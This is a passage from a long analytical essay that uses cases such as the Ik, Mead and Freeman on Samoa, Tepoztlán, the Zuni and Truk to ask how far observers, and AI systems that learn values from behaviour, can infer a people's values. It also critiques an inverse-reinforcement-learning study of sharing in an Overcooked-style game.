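- one in which the recipient was in need, perhaps old and hungry;
- one that began with questions about the earth spirits, including whether they cause trouble for people who don't share;
- one that combined the spirits and the needy recipient.

In the plain version, players gave away 23.3 per cent on average. With a needy recipient they gave 27.8 per cent, a figure that Townsend and colleagues (2021) corrected in a note to *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*. The average across all four versions was about 30 per cent, which implies roughly 35 per cent for the two that mentioned spirits. Only the combined version differed from the plain one by more than chance could easily explain. Overall, the most common choice was to give nothing.

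Townsend and colleagues then pooled 17 similar studies from other societies, in which players gave 35.4 per cent on average. Given the spread between studies, another society's figure would be expected to fall between 18.9 and 51.9 per cent, as the Ik figure does. In a larger, mostly Western collection of experiments, the average was 27.7 per cent, close to the Ik average across all four versions.

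This is a lenient test, since a people who gave 19 per cent would have passed it too. Judging by the spread of gifts across the whole study, the figure for the plain version, which comes from only thirty players, is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Even the top of that range is somewhat below 35.4, so the open letter slightly overstates the result when it describes Ik players as "just as generous" as people elsewhere. The Ik were within the normal range, though towards the lower end in the plain version, which is enough to refute the claim that they are the most selfish people on Earth.

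The 2016 games are much weaker evidence about 1966, when most of the players were not yet adults and many had not been born. The games can't show whether an old man had food taken out of his mouth fifty years earlier, and Townsend and colleagues accept that Turnbull's observations may have been accurate. They dispute his explanation. If selfishness had been a cultural adaptation to chronic scarcity, it should have lasted, because the scarcity has. The Ik still have a hungry season every year, and raiders from neighbouring groups still limit where they can look for food.

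Turnbull could have been right about the Ik's values if their culture had changed by 2016. The games can't exclude that, and Townsend and colleagues write of conventions that collapsed and then re-emerged. But Heine's visit shortens the gap from fifty years to seventeen, and it would be surprising for a people to acquire a culture of selfishness and lose it that quickly, with another famine in between. Hunger is the simpler explanation for what Turnbull saw. Either way, nobody could have used his account to predict how the Ik would treat one another in 1983 or 2016.

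### Games and ordinary life

Townsend's comparison relies on a large body of work that began with *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues, 2001). Field researchers took economic games to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. In the main game, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, so a proposer who also cares only about money, and expects the responder to do the same, offers as little as possible.

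People did not play like that in any of the 15 societies. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Responders among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues connected this with local gift-giving, where a person who accepts a large gift must reciprocate and ranks below the giver until they do. The Orma of Kenya recognised another of the games, in which players contribute money to a common pot, as a *harambee*, a village collection for a school or a road. People faced with an odd request from a stranger seem to have looked for a familiar situation that resembled it and acted as they would there.

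People tended to make higher offers in the games if their society traded more in markets and their work required more cooperation outside the family. Henrich and colleagues concluded that how people played generally reflected their everyday life. This would make value learning much easier, since an hour of games could stand in for a year of fieldwork.

But some of the peoples best known in anthropology for sharing give little in economic games. The Hadza of Tanzania share meat throughout the camp, yet they made low offers in the ultimatum game and rejected many. Polly Wiessner found that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who share constantly in ordinary life, gave relatively little in dictator games, which she described as taking place in "a social and cultural vacuum". Anonymous giving lacks most of the social context of sharing in a small camp, where everybody can see who has meat and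 the person asking for some may be a cousin.

In *Collective Action in Action* (2008), Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking compared what Tsimane forager-farmers in the Bolivian lowlands gave in several standard games with what the same people did at home. They looked at food sharing, visits, beer brewing and drinking, participation in shared work, and contributions to a feast. None of these correlated robustly with giving in the games. Gurven and Winking suggested that costs, benefits and circumstances may predict generous behaviour better than any stable personal trait.

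Their result does not quite contradict Henrich and colleagues, who compared whole societies. One person's choice in one game is a noisy measurement, and some of the noise cancels when a researcher averages over dozens of players. A society's average might therefore be some evidence of its customs even though nobody could identify its generous members from their play. Noise might also hide a real but modest link between a person's play and their conduct at home, which is one reason Gurven and Winking recommended repeating the measurements under varied conditions. But averaging does not remove a distortion that affects all the players alike. If every Ju/'hoan player treats an anonymous game as a break from the usual obligations, the average will be misleading however many players are added.

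The problem may be the use of money. Townsend and colleagues suggest that the Ik associate cash with transactions, and food and housing with sharing. Cash is also scarce, and people need it for the clinic. In *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* (Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2017), 109 Tsimane and 85 Poles played the dictator game with money, food or everyday objects. The kind of goods made little difference. This counts against money as the explanation, at least for the Tsimane, and leaves the game's anonymity and strangeness as the likelier causes.

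The way a researcher introduces a game can matter more than the stakes. Lee Cronk, one of Townsend's co-authors, had earlier asked Maasai men in Kenya to play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Cronk told some of the men that it was an *osotua* game, after a Maasai relationship in which partners give each other what they need when asked. Those men sent less than the others and expected less back. *Osotua* calls for restraint, and a partner who isn't in need has no reason to receive a large gift. A reminder of local ideas about sharing thus lowered the average gift among the Maasai, although it had raised it among the Ik. An observer who measured generosity by the size of the gift would wrongly conclude that the mention of *osotua* made the Maasai men less generous.

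### Onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, published in December 2025, Oliveira, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to have an AI system learn a value from two cultural groups by watching them play a game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States through online work platforms, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist on average, so the team expected them to help more.

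Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every three-onion soup delivered within a 60-second round. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, which helps the neighbour but takes time. In the first round, the participant had the left-hand kitchen. Participants did not know that a computer program controlled the other cook, which signalled for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

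In that round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* by Oliveira, Li and colleagues, gives the same averages and two figures that the journal version leaves out. One is an effect size of 0.40, meaning the gap between the groups was 0.40 times the typical spread within them. The published averages and spreads give about the same number. If sharing followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

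According to a footnote, gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. Ethnicity alone explained about 4 per cent, judging by the test statistic in the published paper. Nearly all the variation was therefore between people in the same group.

Men shared more than women, and gender had about twice the effect of ethnicity. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but only 22 per cent of the White ones. The appendix gives the difference between men and women as "about 10%", but it is unclear of what. If it means 0.1 onions per soup, the mix of men and women would account for roughly a quarter of the gap between the groups. The Latino participants still shared significantly more after the team controlled for gender, age and politics. But the AI system learned from the behaviour without those controls, so what it learned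 about the Latino participants partly reflects the higher proportion of men among them.

Both versions also report that the groups differed significantly only in the first round. In the second, participants moved to the harder kitchen, where the program helped only half of them. In the third, they returned to the easy side. Those who had received help now shared about twice as much as in the first round, while the others hardly changed. The groups may still have differed in the third round, since a difference that isn't significant isn't necessarily zero. But one minute of help from a stranger was enough to shift the behaviour from which the system was supposed to infer a cultural value.

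### What the system learned

The system learned from the first round only. The team cut the play into 2,958 short traces, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when the onion landed on the bridge or in the participant's own pot. In 476 traces, or 16 per cent, the onion landed on the bridge. The team described each moment of the game with 18 hand-chosen numbers, such as the cook's position relative to the stove and whether there was an onion on the bridge. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward.

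The team used standard inverse reinforcement learning, adjusting the network so that a simulated cook ended up in each situation about as often as the human players had. They did this separately for the Latino traces, the White traces, and two artificial extremes, one in which the cook always shared and one in which it never did.

To compare the results, Oliveira and colleagues divided the average reward along a path that ended in sharing by the average along a path that ended in cooking. The ratio was higher for the system trained on Latino players than for the one trained on White players, and both fell between the two extremes. The team then moved the onions, counters and starting positions to make six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three kitchens, more in two, and about the same in one. Without further training, the system trained on Latino players had the higher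 ratio in all six.

This shows that the system had learned something more general than a sequence of moves. But one system's reward function still gave the same higher score for an onion on the bridge, so it is not very surprising that this system kept favouring the bridge. The test compared the two systems with each other, not with Latino or White people cooking in the new kitchens, who might have shared much less when helping meant a long walk.

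A second test differed more from the original game. A simulated agent with a fluctuating income decided at each step whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers carried over two of the learned scores by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". Every agent's score for having the resource itself was 1. The score for the other agent having it was 0.27 in the system trained on Latino players and 0.08 in the one trained on White players. As these scores would suggest, the system trained on Latino players donated more often.

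The researchers linked the two settings themselves, by deciding that a spare onion in a game is the same kind of thing as money in an account. Many people would disagree, and the Ik apparently treat cash and food quite differently. The weights also differ by a factor of more than three, while the players' sharing differed by a factor of 1.7. The two ratios needn't match, because they measure different things, but a system that applies such weights to new decisions could easily exaggerate a small difference between groups.

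Mathematical work may help with part of this. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) model people as weighing their own welfare against that of others, much like the woman with the fraction *w*, and report that their method can reliably identify both what people want for themselves and how altruistic they are. A system that separated the two would be less likely to confuse a player who dislikes helping with one who badly wants to make soup. An observer would still need to find out whether a person gives a stranger in a video game the same weight as a neighbour.

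The University of Washington (2025) said the study suggests that AI "could learn cultural values by observing human behavior". Oliveira and colleagues are more cautious, especially in the journal version, which drops "Moral machines" from the preprint's title and replaces its three suggestions for further work with seven limitations. They measured behaviour and did not ask what participants believed or intended. They studied two groups and one kind of altruism, in a game with a single obvious way to be kind. Participants received a flat two dollars however many soups they delivered, so sharing did not reduce their pay, and the team thinks this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. They also cite Cronk's Maasai players as a warning that one narrow task may not capture a culture's values.

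On this evidence, the system learned how two samples of online workers played one minute of one game, on average. That is a real technical result, and the behaviour may well be partly cultural, since it fits earlier research on the two groups. To call it a value in Kluckhohn's sense, we would need some sign that the players thought they ought to share, and the groups would also have to differ in other settings where helping means giving something up.

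The second requirement would be fairly easy to check. Oliveira and colleagues propose having Latino and White participants play the donation game to see whether they differ in the way the trained systems predict. They write that the AI is culturally misaligned if the two groups don't differ in that way.

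## Was Margaret Mead misled in Samoa, and how could anyone tell?

Margaret Mead, who praised Turnbull's book about the Ik, owed much of her fame to *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), which described an easy-going people who let adolescent girls have love affairs. In 1983, about five years after her death, the anthropologist Derek Freeman described the same people as strict Christians who prized virginity. He later claimed that two Samoan women had fooled Mead with a joke. Their dispute is a harder case for anyone who expects competent observers to agree, because nothing as obvious as the Ik famine separates Mead's Samoa from Freeman's.

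### What Mead set out to test

Mead's professor, Franz Boas, asked her to find out how far the "storm and stress" of adolescence comes from biology and how far culture modifies it. If biology alone made adolescence stormy, it would be stormy everywhere, so one society in which girls grew up calmly would refute the idea. People on both sides of the later dispute call such a case a negative instance.

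According to Paul Shankman's *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead* (2013), Mead was 23 when she reached American Samoa in late August 1925 and stayed for about nine months. After two months on the main island, she moved to Ta'ū, the largest of the three remote Manu'a islands, where she lodged with Americans at a naval dispensary. She collected systematic information on 25 adolescent girls and also interviewed older people, including some men.

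Mead concluded that Samoa was a counterexample to the idea that adolescence is always troubled. She found that girls there grew up with little conflict, and she credited a tolerant society that made few harsh demands on them. Twelve of the 25 adolescent girls she studied had some sexual experience with boys, apparently without much guilt. Mead was writing for the American public and had views on how Americans brought up their daughters. She also generalised freely, and one critic counted more than 150 statements in the book about "Samoans" as a whole.

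### Freeman's Samoa

In *Margaret Mead and Samoa*, Freeman (1983) set out to refute Mead. He described Samoans as competitive and quick to anger. By his account, they beat their children, guarded their daughters' virginity and had a high rate of rape, and their adolescents were under plenty of stress.

Freeman had gathered his evidence over four decades. *Derek Freeman and Margaret Mead* (Shankman, 2009) reconstructs the early part from interviews he gave late in life. Freeman arrived in Western Samoa in April 1940 as a schoolteacher with little training in anthropology, and left in November 1943. He was adopted by a chief's family in Sa'anapu, a village on the south coast of Upolu, and received a title that let him sit in the chiefs' council when it heard serious cases. He learned about sexual conduct partly from nurses in the port town of Apia, who told him that women didn't mind sex but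 wanted to remain virgins until marriage for the sake of prestige. He returned for more fieldwork in the 1960s, and in 1981 he gained access to the court archives of American Samoa.

The journal *Pacific Studies* printed a long reply by Freeman to three reviews of his book in *Book Review Forum on Derek Freeman's Margaret Mead and Samoa* (Ala‘ilima, Wendt and McDowell, 1984). Freeman said that his case rested mainly on Mead's own evidence and on documents from the 1920s, such as newspapers, court records and government commission reports. Some of this evidence damages Mead's account. She had written in 1928 that forcible rape was "completely foreign to the Samoan mind", but Freeman found that the high courts of the two Samoas had convicted twelve Samoan men of rape or attempted rape between 1920 and 1929, five of them in American Samoa. Mead had also written that wars in Manu'a used to kill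 only one or two people, but a war there between 1866 and 1871 killed some 55, nearly 12 per cent of the adult men.

Other parts of Freeman's case were much weaker. To show that Samoan girls were as troubled as girls elsewhere, he assumed from Mead's descriptions that her 25 girls committed one delinquent act a year between them. He converted this to 40 acts per thousand girls, which he reported as about ten times the rate in England and Wales in 1965. Nancy McDowell, an American anthropologist, objected that the two figures used different definitions of delinquency. The sample is also far too small. If a group averages one act a year, chance will produce no acts in more than a third of years and two or more in about a quarter.

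This dispute involves at least four questions, though people who took sides usually treated them as one. Did anyone hoax Mead? Were the two authors describing the same place and period? Did either of them confuse what Samoans said people should do with what people actually did? And was Mead's description right?

### The hoax

In 1983 Freeman suggested only that Samoans might have misled Mead. Four years later he went to Ta'ū with a film crew and met Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, who was 86 and had travelled with Mead for ten days in March 1926. She said on film that Mead had asked her and her friend Fofoa where they went at night, that the two had pinched each other and answered as a joke that they spent their nights with boys, and that Mead had believed them. Freeman published the exchange in 1989 and made it the centrepiece of a second book in 1999. In that book he wrote that the joke took place on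 the island of Ofu on 13 March 1926.

The story convinced many people. In *The Trashing of Margaret Mead*, Shankman names among them the science writer Martin Gardner, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the biologist Richard Dawkins. Almost no one who accepted the story had seen the interviews. Freeman left his papers to a university library in San Diego, where Shankman went through the three interviews.

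The first interview had 13 questions and took about 20 minutes. Galea'i Poumele, a senior Samoan official, asked the questions while Freeman looked on. Poumele was Fofoa's son, and he believed that Mead had portrayed his mother as promiscuous. He told Fa'apua'a that the interview was meant to correct lies that insulted Samoans, and that Mead had written that she and Fofoa were out all night, every night. Mead had not written this. Her book has four sentences about Fa'apua'a, under another name, and none concerns sex.

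The second and third interviews, in 1988 and 1993, took several hours each. Freeman stayed in Australia and wrote the questions, and the Samoan anthropologist Unasa Va'a put them to her. The material on all three interviews runs to more than 140 handwritten pages, of which Freeman had published less than one.

The rest contains answers that Freeman left out. Soon after the passage about the joke, Poumele asked Fa'apua'a whether Mead had asked the two women if they had sex with boys. "Absolutely not," she said. In the second interview, Unasa described Mead's picture of girls who had many lovers before marriage, and Fa'apua'a said no when he asked whether she had told Mead anything like that.

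Fa'apua'a's memory was also unreliable. She described how much Mead had aged by the time of Mead's return to Samoa in 1971, but Fa'apua'a was living in Hawaii that year, and Freeman himself had written that the two never met again after 1926. She placed the joke in a village on Ta'ū and later on the trip to Ofu. She said at one point that Mead had rarely asked such questions, and at another that the joking had gone on for a long time. Freeman emphasized that she had sworn to her testimony on the Bible, but she took the oath nearly six months after the first interview, and the statement she signed was in English, which she said she couldn't read.

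Some of this evidence counts against Shankman as well. If Fa'apua'a's memory was too poor to establish that the joke took place, it was probably too poor to establish what Mead never asked. The records from 1926 are better evidence. For his book *Not Even Wrong* (1996), the anthropologist Martin Orans searched Mead's field notes and found no information, about sex or anything else, that he could attribute to Fa'apua'a. Before the trip, Mead had collected material from a number of girls, and days earlier she had taken explicit notes on sexual conduct from a man. Her notes also mention the Samoan habit of "recreational lying".

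Mead also knew that Fa'apua'a was a *taupou*, a ceremonial virgin whom a high-ranking chief appoints and the whole village guards. If Mead had believed the joke, she could have reported that even the ceremonial virgins had lovers, which would have been a remarkable discovery. Instead, she wrote that villages protected the chastity of the *taupou*. Orans found no change in her notes on the subject after the trip, although a University of Auckland bibliography, *Margaret Mead and Derek Freeman*, classes his book among those biased towards Freeman.

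Some scholars still think the women may have hoaxed Mead. The historian Peter Hempenstall, who later wrote Freeman's biography, argued in a comment on Shankman's article that the women might have joked about other girls' affairs while denying any of their own. He also said that Unasa, who had heard Fa'apua'a's tone and watched her manner, believed she had fooled Mead. Shankman answered that in the second interview Fa'apua'a also denied telling Mead about other girls. The *Review of Freeman on Mead* (2010), on the anthropologist Melvin Konner's website, ranks the interview as the weakest of Freeman's evidence but allows that the hoax claim "may be true".

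The two women may have teased Mead, but Freeman claimed that their joke was the source of her whole account of Samoan sexuality. Her notes show that she had other and better sources. That seems to me about as close as anyone could come to refuting his claim, since it rests on a private conversation in 1926.

*The Dude Troll as Anthropologist* (2018), a post on the anthropology blog Anthrodendum, describes the controversy as ancient history, with Shankman's 2009 book as its official summary until Hempenstall's biography appeared.

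### Two Samoas

Mead worked on Ta'ū, governed by the American navy, in 1925 and 1926. Freeman did most of his fieldwork on Upolu, under New Zealand, from 1940. McDowell thought Freeman had paid too little attention to these differences. She cited the anthropologist Bradd Shore, who found that Samoans throughout the islands share institutions and ideas, but that practices vary widely between villages and even between individuals.

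Freeman answered that Mead had generalised about all Samoans herself, and that a man from Upolu had taught her Samoan manners. He also noted that she had written in 1927 that, without new outside pressure, Samoan culture might stay much the same for two hundred years. These are good replies to Mead's claims about Samoans in general, but they don't show what 25 girls on Ta'ū were doing in 1926.

A restudy of the same island might have been a better test, and Lowell Holmes did one in Manu'a in 1954. He called the reliability of Mead's account "remarkably high". But in 1961 the psychologist Donald Campbell noticed that Holmes's findings contradicted several of her broader claims, and he judged that cultural change could not explain the contradictions. When Freeman challenged Holmes in 1967, Holmes wrote back that his faculty adviser had forced him to soften his criticisms. He said that Mead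 "finds pretty much what she wants to find", though he believed that most of her facts were correct. The letter, which Freeman quoted in his reply to the reviewers, suggests that Holmes disagreed with Mead less about what Samoans did than about what it meant.

Freeman's dates are also a problem. He held that Samoan sexual conduct did not begin to change greatly until the 1950s. But tens of thousands of American servicemen arrived in the islands from 1942, while he was still in Western Samoa, and many had relationships with Samoan women. One mission society reported 1,200 children of these unions on Upolu alone, although the official count was much lower. Shankman points out that families often allowed the relationships and that Freeman left them out of his account. The relationships are hard to reconcile with the idea that Samoa was uniformly strict. But a wartime occupation is a poor guide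 to ordinary life, and some villages imposed curfews on their girls.

### Ideals and conduct

Asking chiefs and pastors how girls should behave is a good way to learn a people's stated ideals, but not their conduct, because people who break a rule tend to hide it. An observer who watches conduct and sees many people break a rule may wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

Malama Meleisea and Penelope Schoeffel, of the National University of Samoa, think Mead and Freeman each made one mistake. In their comment on Shankman's article, they write that Mead's figures on girls' sexual experience were probably accurate, but that she was wrong to say Samoans accepted it. They think Freeman was equally wrong to insist that behaviour followed the ideal.

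Both authors' own evidence supports this reading. In 1967 Freeman made his own count in a village on Upolu. He asked many people about each girl, and listed her as sexually experienced if any of them gave him reason to, even if it was only a rumour.

| | Mead | Freeman |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Ta'ū, 1925–26 | A village on Upolu, 1967 |
| Girls counted | 25 adolescents | 41 aged fourteen to nineteen |
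| Sexually experienced | 12 (48 per cent) | 11 (27 per cent) |
| Public morality, according to the author | Permissive | Strict |
| Awkward passage in the author's own book | Love affairs were "clandestine" and "strictly sub rosa" | Most girls lost the status of virgin by eloping |

If girls in the two places had behaved alike, samples this small would still differ by as much about one time in ten. The girls' ages may also differ between the samples. McDowell suspected that Freeman had judged virginity mostly by church membership, which was supposed to be closed to unmarried girls who were not virgins. Freeman denied it, but his method would still have missed affairs that nobody found out about. The two counts are therefore compatible, and neither fits a society where girls' affairs were unremarkable or one where they were rare.

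Freeman's 1984 reply is closer to this view than his critics tend to admit. He accepted that girls broke the rule to a considerable extent, and said that Mead's gravest error was to miss the rule itself. A brother who caught his unmarried sister with a lover would beat her, and a court in American Samoa tried a man for fornication in 1929. Freeman was right on this point, and Mead's word "clandestine" supports him, because girls would have little reason to hide something everyone permitted.

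Freeman was less careful about the *taupou*. In the 1980s and 1990s he claimed that the system of ceremonial virgins had been intact before, during and after Mead's visit. But in his 1948 thesis he had called it "virtually defunct" in Western Samoa and reported that all five *taupou* titles in Sa'anapu were vacant in 1943. He blamed the cost of the feasts and the missionaries, who suppressed the customs around the office. Families could have given up the office for those reasons and still cared a great deal about their daughters' virginity, so the decline is stronger evidence against Freeman's accuracy than against his view that Samoans held virginity as an ideal.

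Among the few Samoans who follow the dispute, most have sided with Freeman, according to Meleisea and Schoeffel. The writer Albert Wendt praised him for seeing Samoans honestly. In 1999 a chief, Malopa'upo Isaia, demanded that American anthropologists formally withdraw Mead's picture of Samoa and pay compensation. But Freeman's portrait offended people too. Fay Ala’ilima called his book a crusade. Tuaopepe Felix Wendt, who reviewed it "simply as a Samoan", agreed that Mead had made many mistakes but objected to the image of his people that Freeman's evidence created.

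Mead's account of Samoan morality fails Kluckhohn's check, because Samoans who know of it mostly reject it. But their objections are weaker evidence about what girls did in 1926. Meleisea and Schoeffel explain that Samoans have long tied a girl's virginity to the honour of her family and village, and are uncomfortable discussing the gap between this ideal and reality. Samoans who hold the ideal therefore have a reason to deny that girls fell short of it.

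It remains unclear whether the girls themselves valued virginity. A girl who kept an affair secret may have thought it was wrong, or she may only have feared a beating. The nurses in Apia spoke of prestige, which sounds more like a socially rewarded norm than a personal conviction, but they were a few adults in a port town. A program that inferred rewards from a record of who met whom at night would infer that the girls wanted lovers, but it might miss the rule against having them unless the record also showed the trouble they took to avoid being seen. If the program used sermons and chiefs' speeches instead, its results would probably resemble Freeman's account of Samoa.

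### Was adolescence in Samoa calm?

Mead was wrong about rape and about the wars in Manu'a, and she misdescribed public morality. Talbott's *Margaret Mead’s good name, redeemed* reports that even Shankman, her most persistent defender, concedes factual errors and overstatements. Her figures on the girls' conduct have held up better. None of this settles the question Boas sent her to answer, which was about distress.

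Orans thought nobody could settle the question from Mead's book. His title, *Not Even Wrong*, is a phrase physicists use to dismiss a claim too vague to be false, and he applied it to her main conclusions. To test whether Samoan girls had a calm adolescence, a reader would need to know what counted as storm and stress, how many of the 25 girls showed it, and how many American girls would have shown it by the same standard. Mead discussed the girls in trouble in a separate chapter but gave no rate. Freeman complained about this with some justice, but the delinquency rate he invented did not supply the missing information.

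Freeman could also have been entirely right about Samoa without showing that adolescence is stormy everywhere. Samoa was only one counterexample, and McDowell pointed out that anthropologists had described many more since 1928. She also noted that a textbook on adolescence that Freeman himself quoted had concluded that research on ordinary adolescents generally failed to show that stress was inevitable. The sociologist James Côté, who began as an outsider to the dispute, says that later work in several fields has confirmed Mead's general conclusion. The only evidence about the girls on Ta'ū is what Mead wrote down, and she did not record their distress in a way that allows comparison with girls elsewhere.

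## How much does the account depend on who is watching?

Mead and Freeman worked on different islands about fifteen years apart, so both accounts may be accurate. That is harder to believe of Robert Redfield and Oscar Lewis, American anthropologists who both studied Tepoztlán, a village in the highlands south of Mexico City. Redfield went there in 1926, and his 1930 book describes a fairly contented community with a full calendar of festivals. Lewis began work there in 1943, and his 1951 book describes poverty, envy and neighbours who distrusted each other.

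### Happy and unhappy Tepoztecans

The two men wrote to each other about the difference. *Ideal Types and Aging Glands* (Stocking and Redfield, 1989) prints much of Redfield's side of the correspondence, collected by the historian George Stocking after Redfield's death. Lewis told Redfield in May 1948 that he had meant only to supplement the earlier study and had not expected to disagree with it. He sent an account of one family, the Rojas, as a sample. Redfield's wife Margaret, who had been in Tepoztlán with him, replied that if culture is what gives order and significance to life, the account had "very little of culture in it". Lewis answered that the idea of folk cultures being less frustrating than others was "sheer Rousseauian romanticism".

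Redfield wrote that tensions undoubtedly existed in Tepoztecan families and that he looked forward to reading about them. But he and his wife, Margaret, had doubts about the woman who had lived with the Rojas family and gathered the material for Lewis. They thought she had probably never known any way of life but that of her own town, and Margaret suspected her of a middle-class bias. If they were right, Lewis's account contained her assumptions as well as his own.

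Lewis had a similar complaint about Redfield's theory. Redfield had developed the idea of a "folk society", an imagined extreme that is isolated, homogeneous and traditional, to contrast with the city. Lewis thought the idea steered fieldworkers away from psychology and carried a hidden judgement that civilisation had made people worse. Redfield replied that the folk society was a device for raising questions, and that Lewis was "blaming the parlor lamp for not cooking the soup". He admitted admiring the Tepoztecans' sense of what life is about and their rich communal life, but said he also disliked much in the village. He added that Lewis's own values showed wherever Lewis discussed how to help Tepoztecans grow more food and replace magic with science. Lewis, however, had objected only to ethnographers leaving their values unstated.

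In 1954 Lewis conceded that he had been "asking what makes Tepoztecans unhappy" because he thought Redfield had already covered what made them happy. Two days later Redfield listed likely causes of the difference between their accounts: they had asked different questions, the village had changed, research methods had improved, and he and Lewis were different people. He expected there were others.

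The list is sensible, but nobody can say how much each cause contributed, because the observer, the time and the questions all changed together. Redfield had recognised this in 1948, when he told Lewis that it would never be possible to compare their material fully. The two books may not contradict each other much, since the same woman can love the festivals and be sure that her neighbour is stealing from her. The mistake is to read either book as a summary of what life in the village is like or what people there want.

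In *No Matter How We Asked Them, They Convinced Us That They Suffer*, McGoodwin (1978) tested one item on the list separately, which was whether the choice of question decides the overall impression. He asked people in another small Mexican community about both the good and the bad sides of their lives, and the impression was negative either way. But he would have formed a much more positive impression if he had relied on men, or on informants from well-off households.

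McGoodwin considered the negative impression the right one, but that is partly his own judgement, and his result can't show who was right about Tepoztlán. It does make the difference in questions a less satisfying explanation of the disagreement. In 1948 Redfield wondered whether he had found the villagers friendly because he had met open doors and people who wanted to talk, and McGoodwin's result makes that more plausible. Villagers who open their doors to a foreign visitor may well have less to complain about than those who don't.

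### Why a Zuni man refuses office

Ruth Benedict's *Patterns of Culture* (1934) made the Zuni of New Mexico famous as an "Apollonian" people. She took the word from Nietzsche and used it to mean that they valued moderation and distrusted excess, including personal ambition. She wrote that a good Zuni man never seeks to lead, and that men were so reluctant to take office that the others might shut them in a ceremonial room until one gave in.

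Li An-che, a Chinese scholar, spent about three months at Zuni in 1935 and published his doubts two years later. He thought Benedict had mistaken good manners for a lack of ambition. Where he came from, a well-bred man would decline an honour he intended to accept. Li reported that Zuni men did compete for position, sometimes violently.

Li also questioned the work of Ruth Bunzel, another American, who had written that Zuni prayer was the repetition of a fixed formula and not a spontaneous outpouring of the heart. He asked why it couldn't be both. An American Protestant might think a memorised prayer insincere, but many people elsewhere feel most deeply when they say the old words exactly. Li could have been projecting too. He saw Chinese manners at Zuni about as readily as Benedict saw Nietzsche's ideas there, and he had less time there than most ethnographers would want.

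Fear is another possible explanation. Mischa Titiev, who worked among the Hopi, another Pueblo people, found that men avoided taking charge of a lapsed ceremony because the Hopi suspected anyone pushy of being a witch. So a man who turns down office may dislike power, may be polite, or may be afraid of what his neighbours will say about him. In the terms used for the woman with the yams, the first is a value, the second is a norm, and the third is closer to her fear of gossip. Any of these could lead him to refuse, and an observer who has never thought of witchcraft will put the refusal down to dislike of power or politeness.

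By the 1940s the argument had spread to Pueblo life in general. Bennett (1946), in *The Interpretation of Pueblo Culture*, sorted the writers into two groups. Laura Thompson and others described an "organic" society, whose members shared a harmonious view of the universe and cooperated willingly. Esther Goldfrank and others described a repressive society, full of hidden hostility and fear, where adults broke children's will through frightening initiations.

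Bennett pointed out that the two camps hardly disagreed about facts. Both knew that adults whipped Hopi children at initiation, and both knew that people had to cooperate to farm such dry country. Thompson treated the cooperation as part of a harmonious plan of nature, while Goldfrank called it the result of long and often harsh conditioning. Bennett concluded that Thompson admired the solidarity of small communities and that Goldfrank preferred democracy and free self-expression. Thompson cared about the remarkable world view that the Hopi ended up with, and Goldfrank about the means of producing it. Bennett found signs of these preferences in their wording, such as Thompson's reference to the "consummate skill" with which a Hopi man grows corn and Goldfrank's description of restraint as "the price he pays" for living up to his society's ideal.

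Bennett's argument is clever, but he was inferring the anthropologists' values from their behaviour, which is the method in dispute. He acknowledged that he never interviewed them and that he knew the Pueblos from three dances and a two-hour stop at Zuni. In a footnote, he also raised the possibility that Goldfrank and her camp stressed the harsh side of Pueblo life only because they wanted to be frank and objective.

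Bennett believed that the world view and the repression both existed, so he doubted that any number of return visits could show which one an ethnographer should emphasise. I think he was right about emphasis but gave up too easily on the rest of the disagreement. He quotes Titiev's complaint that Thompson barely mentioned the quarrel of 1906, which tore the Hopi village of Oraibi apart. Anyone can check that complaint, and skipping over the quarrel makes a description of Hopi harmony worse, whatever the writer admires. Bennett himself credited the repression camp with looking at how the Pueblos achieved their unity as well as at the result. An observer's values can affect which facts the account includes, and other observers can catch the omissions.

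### Counting couples on Truk

Counting might be more reliable than describing a people with words like "harmonious". Two American anthropologists each took a census of the same island community on Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia now called Chuuk. Goodenough did his fieldwork in 1947, as part of a research programme that the US Navy helped to fund, and described the community in *Property, Kin, and Community on Truk*. John Fischer took his census about three years later. Both wanted to know where couples lived after marriage, which anthropologists use to classify societies. A couple is matrilocal if they live with the wife's kin, patrilocal if they live with the husband's father's kin, and avunculocal if they live with the husband's mother's brother.

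| Where married couples lived | Goodenough's count | Fischer's count |
|---|---|---|
| With the wife's kin (matrilocal) | 71 per cent | 58 per cent |
| In the next largest category | 15 per cent (avunculocal) | 32 per cent (patrilocal) |
| All other arrangements | 14 per cent | 10 per cent |

By Goodenough's figures, Truk was clearly a matrilocal society. By Fischer's, it could instead be classified as one where couples chose which side of the family to live with. Some couples must have moved or died in the three years between the two censuses, but when Goodenough reexamined them in 1956, he concluded that the difference came mainly from how he and Fischer had sorted the households.

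Two observers can classify the same couple's residence differently without either making a mistake about the couple. On Truk, people belonged to their mother's lineage, and lineages held land. Suppose a young man and his wife live with his parents, in a house on land held by his mother's lineage. An observer who looks at who shares the house sees a man living with his father and writes down "patrilocal". An observer who asks whose land it is sees a man living with his own lineage, which includes his mother's brothers, and writes down "avunculocal".

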